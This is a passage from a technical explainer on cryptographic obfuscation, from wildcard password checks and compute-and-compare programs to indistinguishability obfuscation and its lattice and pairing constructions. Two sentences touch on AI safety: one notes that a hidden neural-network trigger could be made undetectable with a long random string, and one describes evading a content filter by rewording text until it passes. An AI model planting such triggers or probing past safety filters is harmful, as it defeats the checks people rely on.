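Lynn and colleagues linked many such checks into an access-control system, in which each correct password reveals a secret and gives access to further checks. This creates a new weakness, because the program confirms each password separately. If a document lies behind five passwords in sequence, and an attacker has narrowed each one to 10,000 possibilities, the attacker needs at most 50,000 guesses. At a million guesses a second, that takes a twentieth of a second, whereas trying all 10^20 combinations would take about three million years. To avoid this weakness, Lynn and colleagues also designed programs that test a whole set of passwords at once and reveal nothing about a partly correct set.

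### Patterns with wildcards

A conjunction is a password check that ignores some positions. For example, the pattern 1\*\*01 accepts any five-bit string that starts with 1 and ends with 01. Hashing the whole input no longer works, because the accepted strings have different hashes. Hashing only the fixed positions would reveal where the wildcards are.

Such a pattern can stay secret only if enough positions are fixed. A 128-bit pattern with 28 wildcards accepts about 268 million strings, but a random string matches it with probability only 2^−100. If only 20 positions are fixed, an attacker can expect to find a match after about a million random tries. The attacker can then flip each bit of that match in turn. If the program rejects the changed string, that position is fixed; otherwise, it is a wildcard. These 128 extra queries reveal the entire pattern.

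*Obfuscating Conjunctions* (Brakerski and Rothblum, 2013) constructed an obfuscator for random patterns with enough fixed positions. It used multilinear maps, which allow limited calculations on encoded numbers. Other researchers later broke several schemes that used such maps. In 2017, researchers showed how to obfuscate a much larger class of programs, which includes conjunctions, under firmer assumptions.

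### Compute-and-compare programs

In *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, Wichs and Zirdelis (2017) considered programs that run an arbitrary efficient computation f on an input x and compare the result with a secret target y. If f(x) = y, the program releases a message z; otherwise it outputs an error symbol. A conjunction can be written in this form by letting f select the input positions that the conjunction fixes and letting y contain the required bits. Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently developed essentially the same construction in *Lockable Obfuscation* and called the target a "lock value".

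Both constructions rely on learning with errors (LWE), in which someone chooses a secret vector s and a random matrix A modulo an integer q, then publishes A and sA + e, where e is a vector of small random errors. The LWE assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish sA + e from a uniformly random vector. Without the errors, anyone could recover s by ordinary algebra. LWE is known to be at least as hard as certain long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) points out that lockable obfuscation is also secure against quantum computers if LWE is hard for them.

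Under this assumption, an efficient attacker cannot distinguish the obfuscated program from a dummy that a simulator builds using only information such as the program's size. The obfuscated code therefore hides f, y and z. This guarantee requires y to be unpredictable even to someone who knows f, z and any other information the attacker has. More precisely, y needs at least λ^ε bits of pseudo-entropy, where λ is the security parameter, which designers raise for more security, and ε is any positive constant. A value has m bits of pseudo-entropy if no efficient observer can distinguish it from one with m bits of min-entropy.

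This guarantee applies to programs drawn at random with unpredictable targets, whereas the 2001 definition covers every program in a family. The difference matters little when the designer can choose the secret at random.

The basic construction represents each output bit of f by a branching program, a layered diagram in which one input bit at each layer determines which of two arrows to follow, until the path ends at 0 or 1. The obfuscator assigns a matrix to every point in the diagram and publishes two further matrices for each layer, one for each value of the input bit. To run the program on x, the user multiplies the published matrices that correspond to the bits of x. For the k-th output bit, this gives approximately S·A_k, where S is a secret matrix that depends on x, and A_k is one of two final matrices, determined by the k-th bit of f(x). Small errors make the result look random,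 so the user cannot tell which final matrix went into it.

The obfuscator hides y by choosing the final matrices so that the ones corresponding to the bits of y add up to zero. If f(x) = y, the user's results add up to S times zero plus small errors, so the total is close to zero. For any other output, the total is almost certainly large. These final matrices look like independent random ones to someone who cannot predict y.

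This version handles only fairly simple computations and needs a target with very high pseudo-entropy. Wichs and Zirdelis reduced the pseudo-entropy requirement by comparing G(f(x)) with G(y), where G stretches a short unpredictable string into a long random-looking one. For more complex computations, they used fully homomorphic encryption. The obfuscator publishes an encryption of f, the user calculates an encryption of f(x) from it, and a small obfuscated program tests whether the result decrypts to y.

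That small program, which contains a decryption key, is useful by itself. The mailbox owner could give the colleague a program that reports when an encrypted message consists of a particular random 128-bit code, known only to the owner and the sender. The colleague could run it on every incoming message without learning the key. The original "Foosball table" filter doesn't qualify, because she can write an email containing the phrase and encrypt it herself.

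Program D from the impossibility proof is also a compute-and-compare program, with b as its target, so LWE is enough to obfuscate D by itself. The guarantee no longer applies once the attacker also holds C, because it requires the target to be unpredictable even to someone who knows D's computation. That computation includes a, so such a person could run C on a to get b.

### When the interesting input is infeasible to find

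Strong passwords, long patterns and compute-and-compare programs with unpredictable targets belong to what cryptographers call evasive families. *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, 2014) defines a family as evasive if, for every fixed input x, a randomly chosen program C from the family satisfies C(x) = 1 with only negligible probability. Equivalently, someone who can make only polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of finding an accepted input. Black-box access therefore reveals almost nothing, and a simulator can replace it by answering 0 to every query.

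Wichs and Zirdelis explain why it can be useful to obfuscate a program that appears to do nothing. People who know enough about the target can make the program respond, while everyone else sees only rejections and learns nothing from the code. A hidden trigger in a neural network could work the same way if its designer chose a long random string as the trigger.

In an example from Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, a software company discovers that certain rare inputs make its product misbehave, and issues a patch that recognises and ignores them. Attackers could study a readable patch to find the dangerous inputs, then use them against computers that have not yet installed the patch. Obfuscating the patch could prevent this if the inputs were infeasible to find without it.

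For this purpose, the obfuscated patch must hide every complete input that triggers it, a property called input-hiding. Average-case VBB security does not always provide this, because it protects one-bit facts about the program, and finding one of many accepted inputs may not reveal any such fact. VBB security does imply input-hiding if each program accepts only polynomially many inputs.

Evasiveness does not guarantee that an obfuscator exists. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues constructed an evasive family of circuits that no obfuscator can protect under the original VBB definition, which requires security for every member of the family. Compute-and-compare programs were the first large class of evasive functions that anyone obfuscated with VBB-style security under a standard assumption.

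A content filter is not evasive. A filter that blocks instructions for making explosives, for example, must respond to many differently worded texts that people can recognise as such instructions, including texts its designer has never seen. Anyone who can write or find one of these texts can submit it, watch the filter respond, and then change a few words at a time to look for a version that passes. No obfuscator can prevent this, because the information comes from the filter's behaviour. The trivial method usually does not apply either, because the filter is too complicated to learn exactly from queries.

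A blocklist of exact files comes closer to meeting the condition. The filter can store salted hashes of the files, and someone who has never seen a listed file and cannot guess its contents learns nothing useful from its hash. But the filter misses any file that differs from the original by even one bit. Loosening the matching to catch altered copies may make forbidden inputs easier to find by querying.

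When a compute-and-compare program recognises an input, it releases a message that an attacker cannot otherwise obtain, so skipping the comparison is useless. A content filter instead withholds something that the rest of the system would have provided. If the filter is a separate component, an attacker who controls the device can disconnect it without learning what it blocks.

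## What indistinguishability obfuscation does and does not protect

The mailbox filter, like most programs that people want to protect, is not in any family with a proven black-box obfuscator. For such programs, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), in the same 2001 paper as the impossibility proof. iO compares obfuscated programs with each other instead of with a black box.

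### The definition

An efficient obfuscator iO, which must preserve behaviour and limit size as before, is an indistinguishability obfuscator if for every efficient attacker A there is a negligible function ε such that

|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

for every two circuits C₀ and C₁ of size n that give the same output on every input. The attacker may even write both circuits. Someone else then tosses a coin, obfuscates one of the two and returns the result, and the attacker should do only negligibly better than chance at naming which one it was. If the circuits differ in size, padding the smaller one with useless gates makes them equal.

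Any VBB obfuscator meets this definition. A simulator that can only query a program gets the same answers from C₀ and C₁, so it outputs 1 with the same probability for both. For each program, the attacker's probability of outputting 1 is within ε of the simulator's, so the attacker's two probabilities are within 2ε of each other.

The reverse is false. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) shows this with password checks. It considers programs written as ordered decision diagrams, which are flow charts that read the input bits in a fixed order and branch on each one. Each function computed by such a diagram has exactly one smallest diagram, and a fast algorithm finds it. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram therefore achieves iO perfectly, because it turns all equivalent diagrams into the same one.

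For a 128-bit password, though, the smallest diagram is a chain of 128 branches, each with one arrow leading onward and one leading to rejection. Anyone can read the password off the chain. This violates VBB security, since someone with black-box access would have to guess the password. It still satisfies iO, because every other diagram for the same check reduces to the same chain. The example depends on the obfuscator having to output a diagram, since one that may output any circuit could hide the password, as a salted hash does.

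### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

The attacker in the 2001 proof distinguishes program C from the all-zero program Z. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) doesn't have to make these two look alike, because they behave differently on the secret input a. To break iO, the attack would have to distinguish two versions of C with identical behaviour. It can't, because it only feeds the code to D and reads the output, which is the same for both versions.

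Barak and colleagues also pointed out that iO exists if the obfuscator can run for an unlimited time. It goes through all circuits, smallest first and in dictionary order within each size, and outputs the first one that agrees with the original on every input. Two equivalent circuits therefore get the same obfuscated circuit, so even an attacker with unlimited time could not tell which one went in. For 128-bit inputs, checking even one candidate on every input would be as infeasible as trying every 128-bit key.

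The output of this procedure can be easy to read. It is one of the smallest circuits that compute the same function as the original, and for the mailbox filter that circuit might well contain the key in plain form.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in a paper also called *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, compare obfuscation to multiplying out a formula. The expression (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16 expands to eight terms, and a reader who sees only those terms cannot tell which formula they came from. With many variables, the expansion can be exponentially longer than the original, so an efficient obfuscator produces a "pseudocanonical form" instead. Its output varies from run to run, but no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

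### As good as any other obfuscator

iO is easiest to use when the secret plays no part in what the program does. Suppose a software company makes a cheap edition of its product by disabling the expensive features in the menus but leaving their code in place. Its programmers could instead have cut the code out, which takes more work and might introduce bugs. After padding, the two editions have the same size and behaviour, so a buyer cannot tell their obfuscated versions apart. The buyer of the quick version therefore cannot recover the missing features, and the company never has to write the careful version.

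A key that every run uses is harder to protect. Barak uses the mailbox filter to illustrate the difficulty. Showing that iO protects the key seems to require finding an equivalent filter that does not leak it, but anyone who had such a filter could share it without using iO.

Goldwasser and Rothblum partly solved this problem. They called an obfuscator O "best-possible" if, for every efficient learner L, there is an efficient simulator S such that L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are indistinguishable whenever C₁ and C₂ have the same size and behaviour. Whatever someone can learn from the obfuscated program, they could also learn from any program of the original's size that does the same job.

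Every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator has this property. Given C₂, the simulator obfuscates it and runs L on the result. Since O(C₁) and O(C₂) are indistinguishable, what L extracts from them is too. The proof fails for the slow dictionary search because the simulator has to run the obfuscator.

It follows that iO can match obfuscators that nobody has invented. Suppose some unknown obfuscator B could turn a program P of 1,000 gates into one of a million gates that hides a certain secret. The designer pads P to a million gates and applies iO. The padded P and B(P) have the same size and behaviour, so their iO obfuscations are indistinguishable. Applying iO to B(P) cannot reveal the secret, because anyone holding B(P) could do that themselves. The obfuscation of the padded P must therefore hide the secret too. The designer has to guess how large B's output would be, but doesn't need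 to know how B works.

Under strong assumptions, Wee's obfuscator is a suitable B for password checks. If those assumptions are true, an indistinguishability obfuscator for all circuits, applied to a password check with enough padding, also hides a password that attackers cannot guess.

The guarantee is only relative, however. The obfuscated program is itself one of the programs with the given behaviour, so any efficient method that extracts a secret from all of them also works on the obfuscated one. For example, in the artificial signature scheme of Barak and colleagues, the key can be recovered from any program that produces the signatures. For most real programs, nobody knows whether an equivalent program that hides the secret exists. Goldwasser and Rothblum write that their notion gives "no absolute guarantee" about what stays hidden.

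### Hiding a key by puncturing it

In 2013 Sahai and Waters introduced punctured programming, a method for proving that a particular key stays hidden in an obfuscated program even though every run uses it. One of its first uses was to carry out Diffie and Hellman's plan to turn a private-key cipher into public-key encryption by publishing an obfuscated encryption program.

The cipher uses two tools. G is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random 128-bit string r into a 256-bit string that looks random. F is a pseudorandom function with key K and a one-bit output. To encrypt a bit m, the program E_K takes m and a fresh random r, computes t = G(r), and outputs

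(t, F_K(t) ⊕ m).

Whoever knows K can compute F_K(t) and remove it to recover m. The owner keeps K and publishes iO(E_K) as the public key.

The scheme needs the generator G to hide r. If the ciphertext contained r itself, an eavesdropper could run the public program on r with m = 0, read off the masking bit and decrypt the message. The ciphertext contains t instead, so the eavesdropper would have to invert G to find an r that produces it.

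The proof also needs a punctured key, a version of K that computes F_K everywhere except at one chosen point t\*. F_K(t\*) looks random to someone who has only the punctured key. A standard design for F makes such keys easy to produce. It places K at the root of a binary tree and uses a generator to turn the value at each node into values for its two children. The 256 bits of t select a path from the root to a leaf, whose value is the output. The punctured key consists of the values of the 256 nodes that branch off the path to t\*, which are enough to compute every leaf except the one for t\*.

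Suppose an attacker has the public program and a ciphertext (t\*, F_K(t\*) ⊕ m), where t\* = G(r\*), and wants to find m. Sahai and Waters change this setup in three steps, none of which the attacker can detect.

1. They replace t\* with a truly random 256-bit string. Noticing this would mean distinguishing G's output from random. G has at most 2^128 possible outputs among the 2^256 strings of this length, so the chance that the new t\* is one of them is at most 2^−128.
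2. They replace K inside the encryption program with the key punctured at t\*. The program only ever evaluates F on outputs of G, and t\* is not one, so the old and new programs agree on every input. Once both are padded to the same size, iO makes the change undetectable.
3. They replace F_K(t\*) in the ciphertext with a random bit. The attacker now has a program that contains only the punctured key, and so cannot tell the difference.

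At this point a random bit that appears nowhere else masks m, so the attacker can do no better than guess. Each replacement changed the attacker's chance of success by a negligible amount, so in the original situation, where the program contains all of K, that chance is at most negligibly above one half. An attacker who could extract K from the published program would decrypt correctly every time, so extracting K must be infeasible.

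This also resolves Barak's puzzle. The program with the punctured key leaks less, but it only has to exist within the proof. The owner could not have published it instead, because the missing point has to match a ciphertext that nobody has sent yet, and each new ciphertext needs a different missing point.

The method requires a cipher designed for it. In some ciphers, encryption and decryption are the same operation, so anyone with a published encryption program can also decrypt, even if the program is a perfect black box. AES applies its key to every 128-bit block it receives, so there is no unused input at which to puncture the key. The proof therefore does not apply to an obfuscated AES program.

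### The mailbox filter with two keys

A different replacement, functional encryption, works for the mailbox filter. It generalizes the filter by letting a key holder learn a chosen function of an encrypted message and nothing else. Barak credits Garg, Gentry, Halevi, Raykova, Sahai and Waters with deriving it from iO in 2013.

In their design, the sender encrypts each email under two public keys and attaches a proof that both copies contain the same text. The filter checks the proof, decrypts the first copy with the first private key and searches for "Foosball table". A second filter could do the same with the second copy, using only the second private key. If false statements have no valid proofs, the two filters give the same output on every input, so the colleague cannot tell which one she has been given. The second filter contains no information about the first private key beyond what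 is public. If she could extract that key from the first filter, the same method would have to work on the second, which would mean breaking the encryption with public information alone.

A complete security proof must also show that the filter doesn't leak the text of private emails. This requires an intermediate step in which the two copies contain different texts, so the designers use a proof system in which exactly one false statement can have a valid proof.

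Running the original filter through an indistinguishability obfuscator does not give its owner this guarantee. That filter has one key and no proofs, and nobody has shown that an equivalent program hides the key. To get the guarantee, the owner would have to change how people encrypt the mail.

Like any obfuscator, iO does not prevent code lifting. This is harmless for a public encryption program, since everyone is supposed to have a copy, but it can be harmful for other programs. *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* gives the example of a program that signs certificates with a certificate authority's key. Anyone who has the obfuscated code can keep signing certificates indefinitely. The obfuscated program also keeps any bugs that affect the original's output, because it must behave the same way.

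### Programs that differ only where nobody can look

iO guarantees nothing about two programs that differ on even one input. This matters for witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can open it. With iO, the sender can obfuscate a program that contains a secret bit and releases it to anyone who enters a valid solution to, say, an enormous sudoku. If the sudoku has no solution, the versions containing 0 and 1 both reject every input, so iO hides the bit. If a solution exists but would take a million years to find, the two versions differ on that solution and the definition no longer applies.

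Differing-inputs obfuscation (diO), which Barak and colleagues also proposed in 2001, would cover this case. It requires the obfuscations of two programs to be indistinguishable whenever it is infeasible to find an input on which the programs' outputs differ. In *On Extractability (a.k.a. Differing-Inputs) Obfuscation*, Boyle, Chung and Pass (2013) state this in reverse, requiring that anyone who can tell the two obfuscations apart can also find an input on which the original programs' outputs differ.

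Cryptographers liked diO because it is easier to use than iO, but there are good reasons to doubt that it exists in general. In *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, Garg, Gentry and colleagues constructed a counterexample from digital signatures. Two programs, C₀ and C₁, each take a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, C₀ outputs 0 and C₁ outputs 1; otherwise both output 0. Finding an input on which they differ means forging a signature, so diO would have to make their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

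The attacker also receives an obfuscated helper program containing the signing key. The helper accepts any program up to a certain size, hashes its code to get a message, signs that message, runs the program on the message and signature, and returns the one-bit result. When the attacker submits the obfuscated C₀ or C₁, the returned bit reveals which one it is. As in the 2001 proof, the attack works by giving one program to another as input.

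This defeats diO only if the helper does not also let the attacker forge signatures. With black-box access it doesn't, because each call reveals one bit about a signature on a fresh message. That an obfuscated helper is equally safe is a conjecture. Either the conjecture is false or general diO with extra information is impossible, and Garg and colleagues found the second more believable. Anyone who disproved the conjecture for a particular obfuscator could prove it by forging a signature, but Garg and colleagues knew of no such attack.

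Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters (2016), in *New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation*, replaced the conjecture with a much more ordinary assumption. They showed that if sub-exponentially secure one-way functions exist, then sub-exponentially secure diO for programs that accept inputs of any length does not. Sub-exponential security is a strong form of security in which the attacker's chance of success shrinks roughly like 2^−(n^c), where n is the security parameter and c > 0 is some constant.

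Their proof protects the helper with iO and a signature key that can be punctured at one message. It rules out forgeries on k-bit messages one message at a time, which takes 2^k rounds of replacements. The attacker's advantage in each round must be far smaller than 2^−k for the total to stay small, so they need the stronger assumption. Bellare and colleagues note that the result does not apply if the programs' input length has a fixed limit, or if the extra information is shorter than the programs.

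Some uses of diO may still be safe when the attacker's extra information is harmless. But Garg and colleagues point out that each use then needs its own assumption and argument, which makes diO much less appealing as a general tool.

### What iO requires of the world

If P = NP, indistinguishability obfuscation exists but protects almost nothing of value. The dictionary search is slow because the obfuscator has to find the first circuit that matches the original on every input, and P = NP would make such searches fast. It would also make every one-way function easy to invert, so the punctured-key construction would have no generator G or pseudorandom function F to use, and anyone could recover a password from its hash.

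iO alone therefore cannot imply that one-way functions exist. VBB obfuscation can, even if it works only for password checks, as Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, proved. For iO they needed one further assumption, which is roughly that no efficient randomised algorithm solves all problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. More precisely, no such algorithm may succeed even if it has to work only for infinitely many input sizes.

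The basic argument uses a circuit Z that always outputs 0. The function f(x) = iO(Z; x) obfuscates Z using the random choices x. Suppose an algorithm could invert f, that is, find random choices that turn Z into a given obfuscated circuit. It could then be used to test whether a logical formula C of the same size as Z has an input that makes it true, by obfuscating C and giving the algorithm the result.

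- If no input makes C true, C is equivalent to Z. The inverter cannot tell the obfuscated C from an obfuscated Z, so it succeeds about as often as usual.
- If some input makes C true, the obfuscated C outputs 1 on that input. No random choices could have produced it from Z, so the inverter always fails.

A few repetitions would settle the question for any formula. Answering that question is as hard as any problem in NP, so if the assumption is true, nobody can invert f. The argument requires an obfuscator that never changes a program's behaviour. Komargodski and colleagues extended it to obfuscators that occasionally make mistakes, using a function that obfuscates Z twice.

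One-way functions are enough to build both G and F. With an indistinguishability obfuscator, the assumption that some NP problems are hard in the worst case would therefore be enough for public-key encryption. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) instead derives public-key encryption from sub-exponentially secure iO and the assumption that no single system for proving logical formulas always gives proofs close to the shortest possible.

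Efficient iO almost certainly cannot be secure against attackers with unlimited computing time. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that such security, even for simple logical formulas, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard problem classes that most complexity theorists believe does not collapse. Any usable iO must therefore depend on problems that attackers lack the time to solve. Goldberg and colleagues report a strong consensus among cryptographers that iO probably exists, largely because of a construction based on well-studied problems of this sort.

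## How indistinguishability obfuscation is built and what it costs

Cryptographers had a definition of iO in 2001 but no plausible and efficient way to build it until 2013, when Garg, Gentry, Halevi, Raykova, Sahai and Waters published the first candidate. Attacks on its main ingredient followed within a few years. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai built iO from assumptions cryptographers already trusted, but their construction is far too slow to run. The faster designs published since depend on newer, less tested assumptions.

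### The first candidate

The 2013 candidate turns a program into a product of matrices and then disguises the matrices. Apon, Huang and colleagues built a working version in 2014. Their paper, *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, illustrates the steps with a single AND gate.

The gate becomes a diagram with four points: start, middle, accept and reject. From start, an arrow leads to middle if the input bit x₁ is 1 and to reject if it is 0. From middle, an arrow leads to accept if x₂ is 1 and to reject if it is 0. The obfuscator writes the arrows for each value of each bit as a 4-by-4 matrix of zeros and ones, making four matrices. To run the gate, the user multiplies the two matrices that match x₁ and x₂. One entry of the product is 1 if a path leads from start to accept, and 0 otherwise.

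Anyone could read the program off these matrices, so the obfuscator scrambles them. It chooses random invertible matrices R₀, R₁ and R₂, then replaces M₁ with R₀M₁R₁⁻¹ and M₂ with R₁M₂R₂⁻¹. When the user multiplies the two in the right order, R₁⁻¹ and R₁ cancel. Two extra vectors remove R₀ and R₂ from the ends.

Longer programs read the same input bit at several layers, so an attacker can also use the matrix for 0 at one layer and the matrix for 1 at another. The random matrices still cancel, and the attacker gets the result of a computation that the original program never performs.

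To prevent this, the 2013 design encodes every matrix entry with a multilinear map. Users can add and multiply the encoded numbers but can learn only whether a final result is zero. Each encoding also carries a set of labels. Users can multiply two encodings only if their sets do not overlap, and the zero test works only on a result that carries every label. Suppose the program reads a bit twice. The obfuscator could give the two matrices for 0 the sets {1, 2} and {3}, and the two for 1 the sets {1} and {2, 3}. Using the same bit value for both reads gives {1, 2, 3}. An attacker who uses different values gets either {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which overlap, or {1} and {3}, which leave out label 2.

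Matrix products are practical only for fairly simple programs. For a large circuit, the user does the main computation under fully homomorphic encryption, and the obfuscated matrix program only checks and decrypts the result.

The candidate attracted more excitement than it justified. According to *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software*, one headline said it could make software "unhackable", and Sahai corrected the misunderstanding in the comments section.

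### Why the maps failed

Nobody had a multilinear map whose security followed from a well-known problem. *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (Halevi, Halevi and colleagues, 2017) lists three usable candidates, all very inefficient and poorly understood.

Apon and his co-authors used one by Coron and co-workers. Leaving out some details, it encodes a number m as

u = (r·g + m)/z modulo p,

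where g and p are secret primes, r is a small random number and z is a secret mask. Multiplying a finished result by a public test number removes the mask. What remains is small if m = 0 and large otherwise.

The weakness is in the zero test. When m = 0, the result is too small to have wrapped around the modulus, so it is an ordinary whole number that equals a simple expression in the secrets. Every successful test therefore gives an attacker an exact equation. With enough related equations, the attacker can recover the secrets by linear algebra. Cryptographers call this a zeroizing attack. An obfuscator can't easily avoid producing zeros, because users read the program's output by checking for them.

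Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) describe the years after 2013 as cycles of attacks and fixes. Many constructions had no security proof outside idealised models, and others had proofs that relied on assumptions their designers had invented for the purpose. Researchers then tried to reduce how many encoded numbers the map had to multiply together. They got down to three, but the only available maps for three were the ones attackers had been breaking. For products of two, cryptographers already had pairings from elliptic curves, which they had used and studied for years, so the remaining problem was to get from three to two.

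### Building iO from trusted assumptions

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that iO exists for all circuits if four assumptions hold with sub-exponential security.

- Learning with errors (LWE) is hard. This is the lattice problem behind compute-and-compare obfuscation.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard modulo a large prime. As in LWE, an attacker who sees a random matrix A must not be able to distinguish sA + e from a random vector. Here, though, most equations are exactly right, and the rest are off by a random amount.
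- A local pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches n random bits to n^(1+τ) bits, for some τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- Pairings are secure in a standard sense. In each of two elliptic-curve groups, someone who sees g^x and g^y cannot distinguish g^(xy) from a random element.

LPN shows why such assumptions are credible. If the secret s has ℓ = 10,000 entries and the error rate is 1/√ℓ, about one equation in 100 is wrong. An attacker could pick 10,000 equations and solve them, but this works only if all of them are right, and the chance of that is about 2 in 10^44. People have worked on closely related decoding problems since the 1950s without finding a fast method.

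The construction starts from an obfuscator that outputs the program's whole truth table. This is perfectly secure because equivalent programs have identical tables, but impractical because a table for n-bit inputs has 2^n entries. Earlier researchers had proved that an obfuscator that runs for about 2^n steps can be turned into an efficient one, using other known steps, if its output has size only about 2^(n(1−ε)) for some ε > 0. With 20-bit inputs and ε = 0.1, that would mean a size of about 262,000 instead of 1,049,000.

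To get this saving, Jain and his co-authors encrypt the program so that anyone can expand the ciphertext into the program's truth table but learn nothing else. Each entry in the expanded table is a scrambled version of the output C(x), which anyone can decode. Scrambling means that each bit takes only very simple operations to compute, even when C is complicated. But each entry needs fresh random bits, and storing them for all 2^n entries would cancel the saving, so the ciphertext contains a short seed that the local generator expands into those bits.

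The user has to expand the seed without seeing it, using the pairing. The pairing lets the user add hidden numbers, multiply two of them once, and check whether the result is zero. That is enough to evaluate polynomials of degree 2. A suitable local generator must use at least five seed bits for each output bit, so its polynomial generally has a higher degree.

LPN allows most of this work to happen in public. The obfuscator publishes A and

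b = sA + e + σ,

where σ is the seed. If LPN is hard, b looks random and reveals nothing about σ. Now b − sA equals the seed except at the few positions with errors, so the generator can run on b − sA instead. The calculation may use b as often as necessary, because b is public. Only products of entries of s cause difficulty. The obfuscator calculates products of up to three entries in advance and hides them with the pairing, so one further multiplication is enough for a generator of degree five. The vector s is much shorter than the seed, so these products still fit.

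If the errors affect one position in 100 and every output bit depends on five positions, about 5% of the output bits may be wrong. The obfuscator adds a compressed list of corrections. Reading this list also takes only one multiplication of hidden numbers, so the whole calculation has degree 2 in the hidden values, which a pairing can handle.

This produces functional encryption, the generalized form of the mailbox filter. In 2015, Ananth and Jain, and separately Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, published a method that turns it into iO by adding the input one bit at a time. The obfuscated program consists of an encryption of C with an empty input, a decryption key for each input bit, and a final key for the output. The first key produces two ciphertexts, one containing C with the input 0 and the other containing C with the input 1. The user keeps the one that matches the first bit of the desired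 input x and applies the next key to it. After the last bit, the user has an encryption of C with the complete input x, and the final key reveals C(x).

Each of these decryptions has to run the encryption algorithm for the next step. With a 128-bit input, one heavy cryptographic algorithm runs inside another 128 times. In the June essay *Obfuscation*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2026) estimates that the running time of such schemes is above λ^10, where breaking the scheme takes about 2^λ steps. For λ = 100, that is more than 10^20 steps. In a passage that the news outlet Unchained quotes, Buterin expects conservative parameters to give running times "longer than the lifetime of the universe".

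The list of assumptions has shrunk since 2020. Jain, Lin and Sahai removed LWE in a follow-up paper and based the construction on a local generator, LPN and a slightly different pairing assumption. In 2025 Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan replaced the local generator with another variant of LPN. All these versions still rely on pairings, which a large quantum computer could break in polynomial time.

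### The lattice route and evasive LWE

Lattice problems such as LWE have no known fast quantum attack, so several groups have tried to build iO from lattices alone. Plain LWE has not been enough, so many recent designs add an assumption called evasive LWE.

The evasive LWE assumption concerns a public matrix B with a trapdoor, secret information that lets the designer find a short matrix K such that BK = P for any chosen P. A user who has SB + E, where S is secret and E contains small errors, can multiply by K to get SP + EK, which is close to SP. The assumption is that K is useful for nothing else. More exactly, if SB and SP, each with fresh errors, look random to someone without K, then SB with errors should still look random to someone who has K.

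Whether this is true depends on how the designer chooses P and on what else the attacker knows. Evasive LWE is therefore a large family of assumptions, some of which may be false. The riskier "private-coin" versions let the designer hide the random choices behind P.

In 2025 Hsieh, Jain and Lin, as well as Agrawal, Modi, Yadav and Yamada, published attacks on private-coin evasive LWE, including the form of the assumption that Agrawal, Kumari and Yamada had used in a 2024 functional encryption scheme. Hsieh and co-workers called theirs zeroizing attacks, the name also used for the attacks that broke the multilinear maps. Suegami's *Diamond iO* (2025), the slides of a talk about an obfuscator based on that scheme, lists two possible repairs. Designers can round intermediate results, as Agrawal and co-workers did in an updated version, or require an honestly designed pseudorandom function inside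 the scheme. The second repair suggests that the attacks need a specially constructed function, so an ordinary implementation might escape them. Both repairs block known attacks but do not prove that the assumption is true, which leaves designers in much the same position as those of multilinear maps a decade earlier.

Hsieh, Jain and Lin also proposed a lattice-based iO scheme that relies on a different assumption, called circular security with random opening. Suegami left open whether this assumption could replace evasive LWE without making the constructions more complicated.

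### Diamond iO

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes the step in which every input bit triggers another encryption and uses matrix multiplications instead.

The user receives an encoding for each bit m, of the form

s(B − mG) + e,

where s is a secret vector, B is a public matrix for that bit, G is a fixed public matrix and e is a small error. From the encodings of two bits, the user can calculate an encoding of their sum or product. The result has its own public matrix, which depends on the computation but not on the bits.

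Multiplication works only if the user knows one of the two bits, so the secret program cannot go into the encodings unencrypted. The obfuscator first encrypts it with fully homomorphic encryption. The user knows the bits of this ciphertext and can compute on them. Decrypting the result mainly requires multiplying the resulting ciphertext by the decryption key. The user knows that ciphertext, so encodings of the key are enough.

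At the end, the user has the program's output hidden under a mask sA_F, where A_F is the public matrix for the whole computation. The obfuscator provides data that let the user calculate this mask, subtract it and round away the errors. Any other computation would give a different matrix, and the user could not remove the mask.

The user still needs encodings of an input that the obfuscator doesn't know in advance. Publishing encodings of both 0 and 1 with the same s and B would be fatal, because

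s(B − 0·G) − s(B − 1·G) = sG,

apart from small errors, and s is easy to calculate from that. Using separate matrices for every possible input would be safe but would require an exponential number of them.

Diamond iO changes the secret vector instead. For an input x₁, x₂, …, x_L, the secret becomes

s_x = s·S_(1,x₁)·S_(2,x₂)···S_(L,x_L),

where the obfuscator has chosen two secret matrices for each position, one for 0 and one for 1. The user begins with sB₀ plus errors. The obfuscator has used trapdoors to create short matrices K that turn sB₀ into approximately s·S_(1,0)·B₁ or s·S_(1,1)·B₁, and so on for each position. For a 64-bit input, it publishes 128 such matrices, and the user multiplies by 64 of them. Two different inputs lead to different secrets, so the fatal subtraction no longer works.

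These chains of short matrices come from a multilinear map that Gentry, Gorbunov and Halevi proposed in 2015. Buterin notes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (July 2026) that using the map to run a whole program turned out to be insecure. Diamond iO uses the map only to insert the input.

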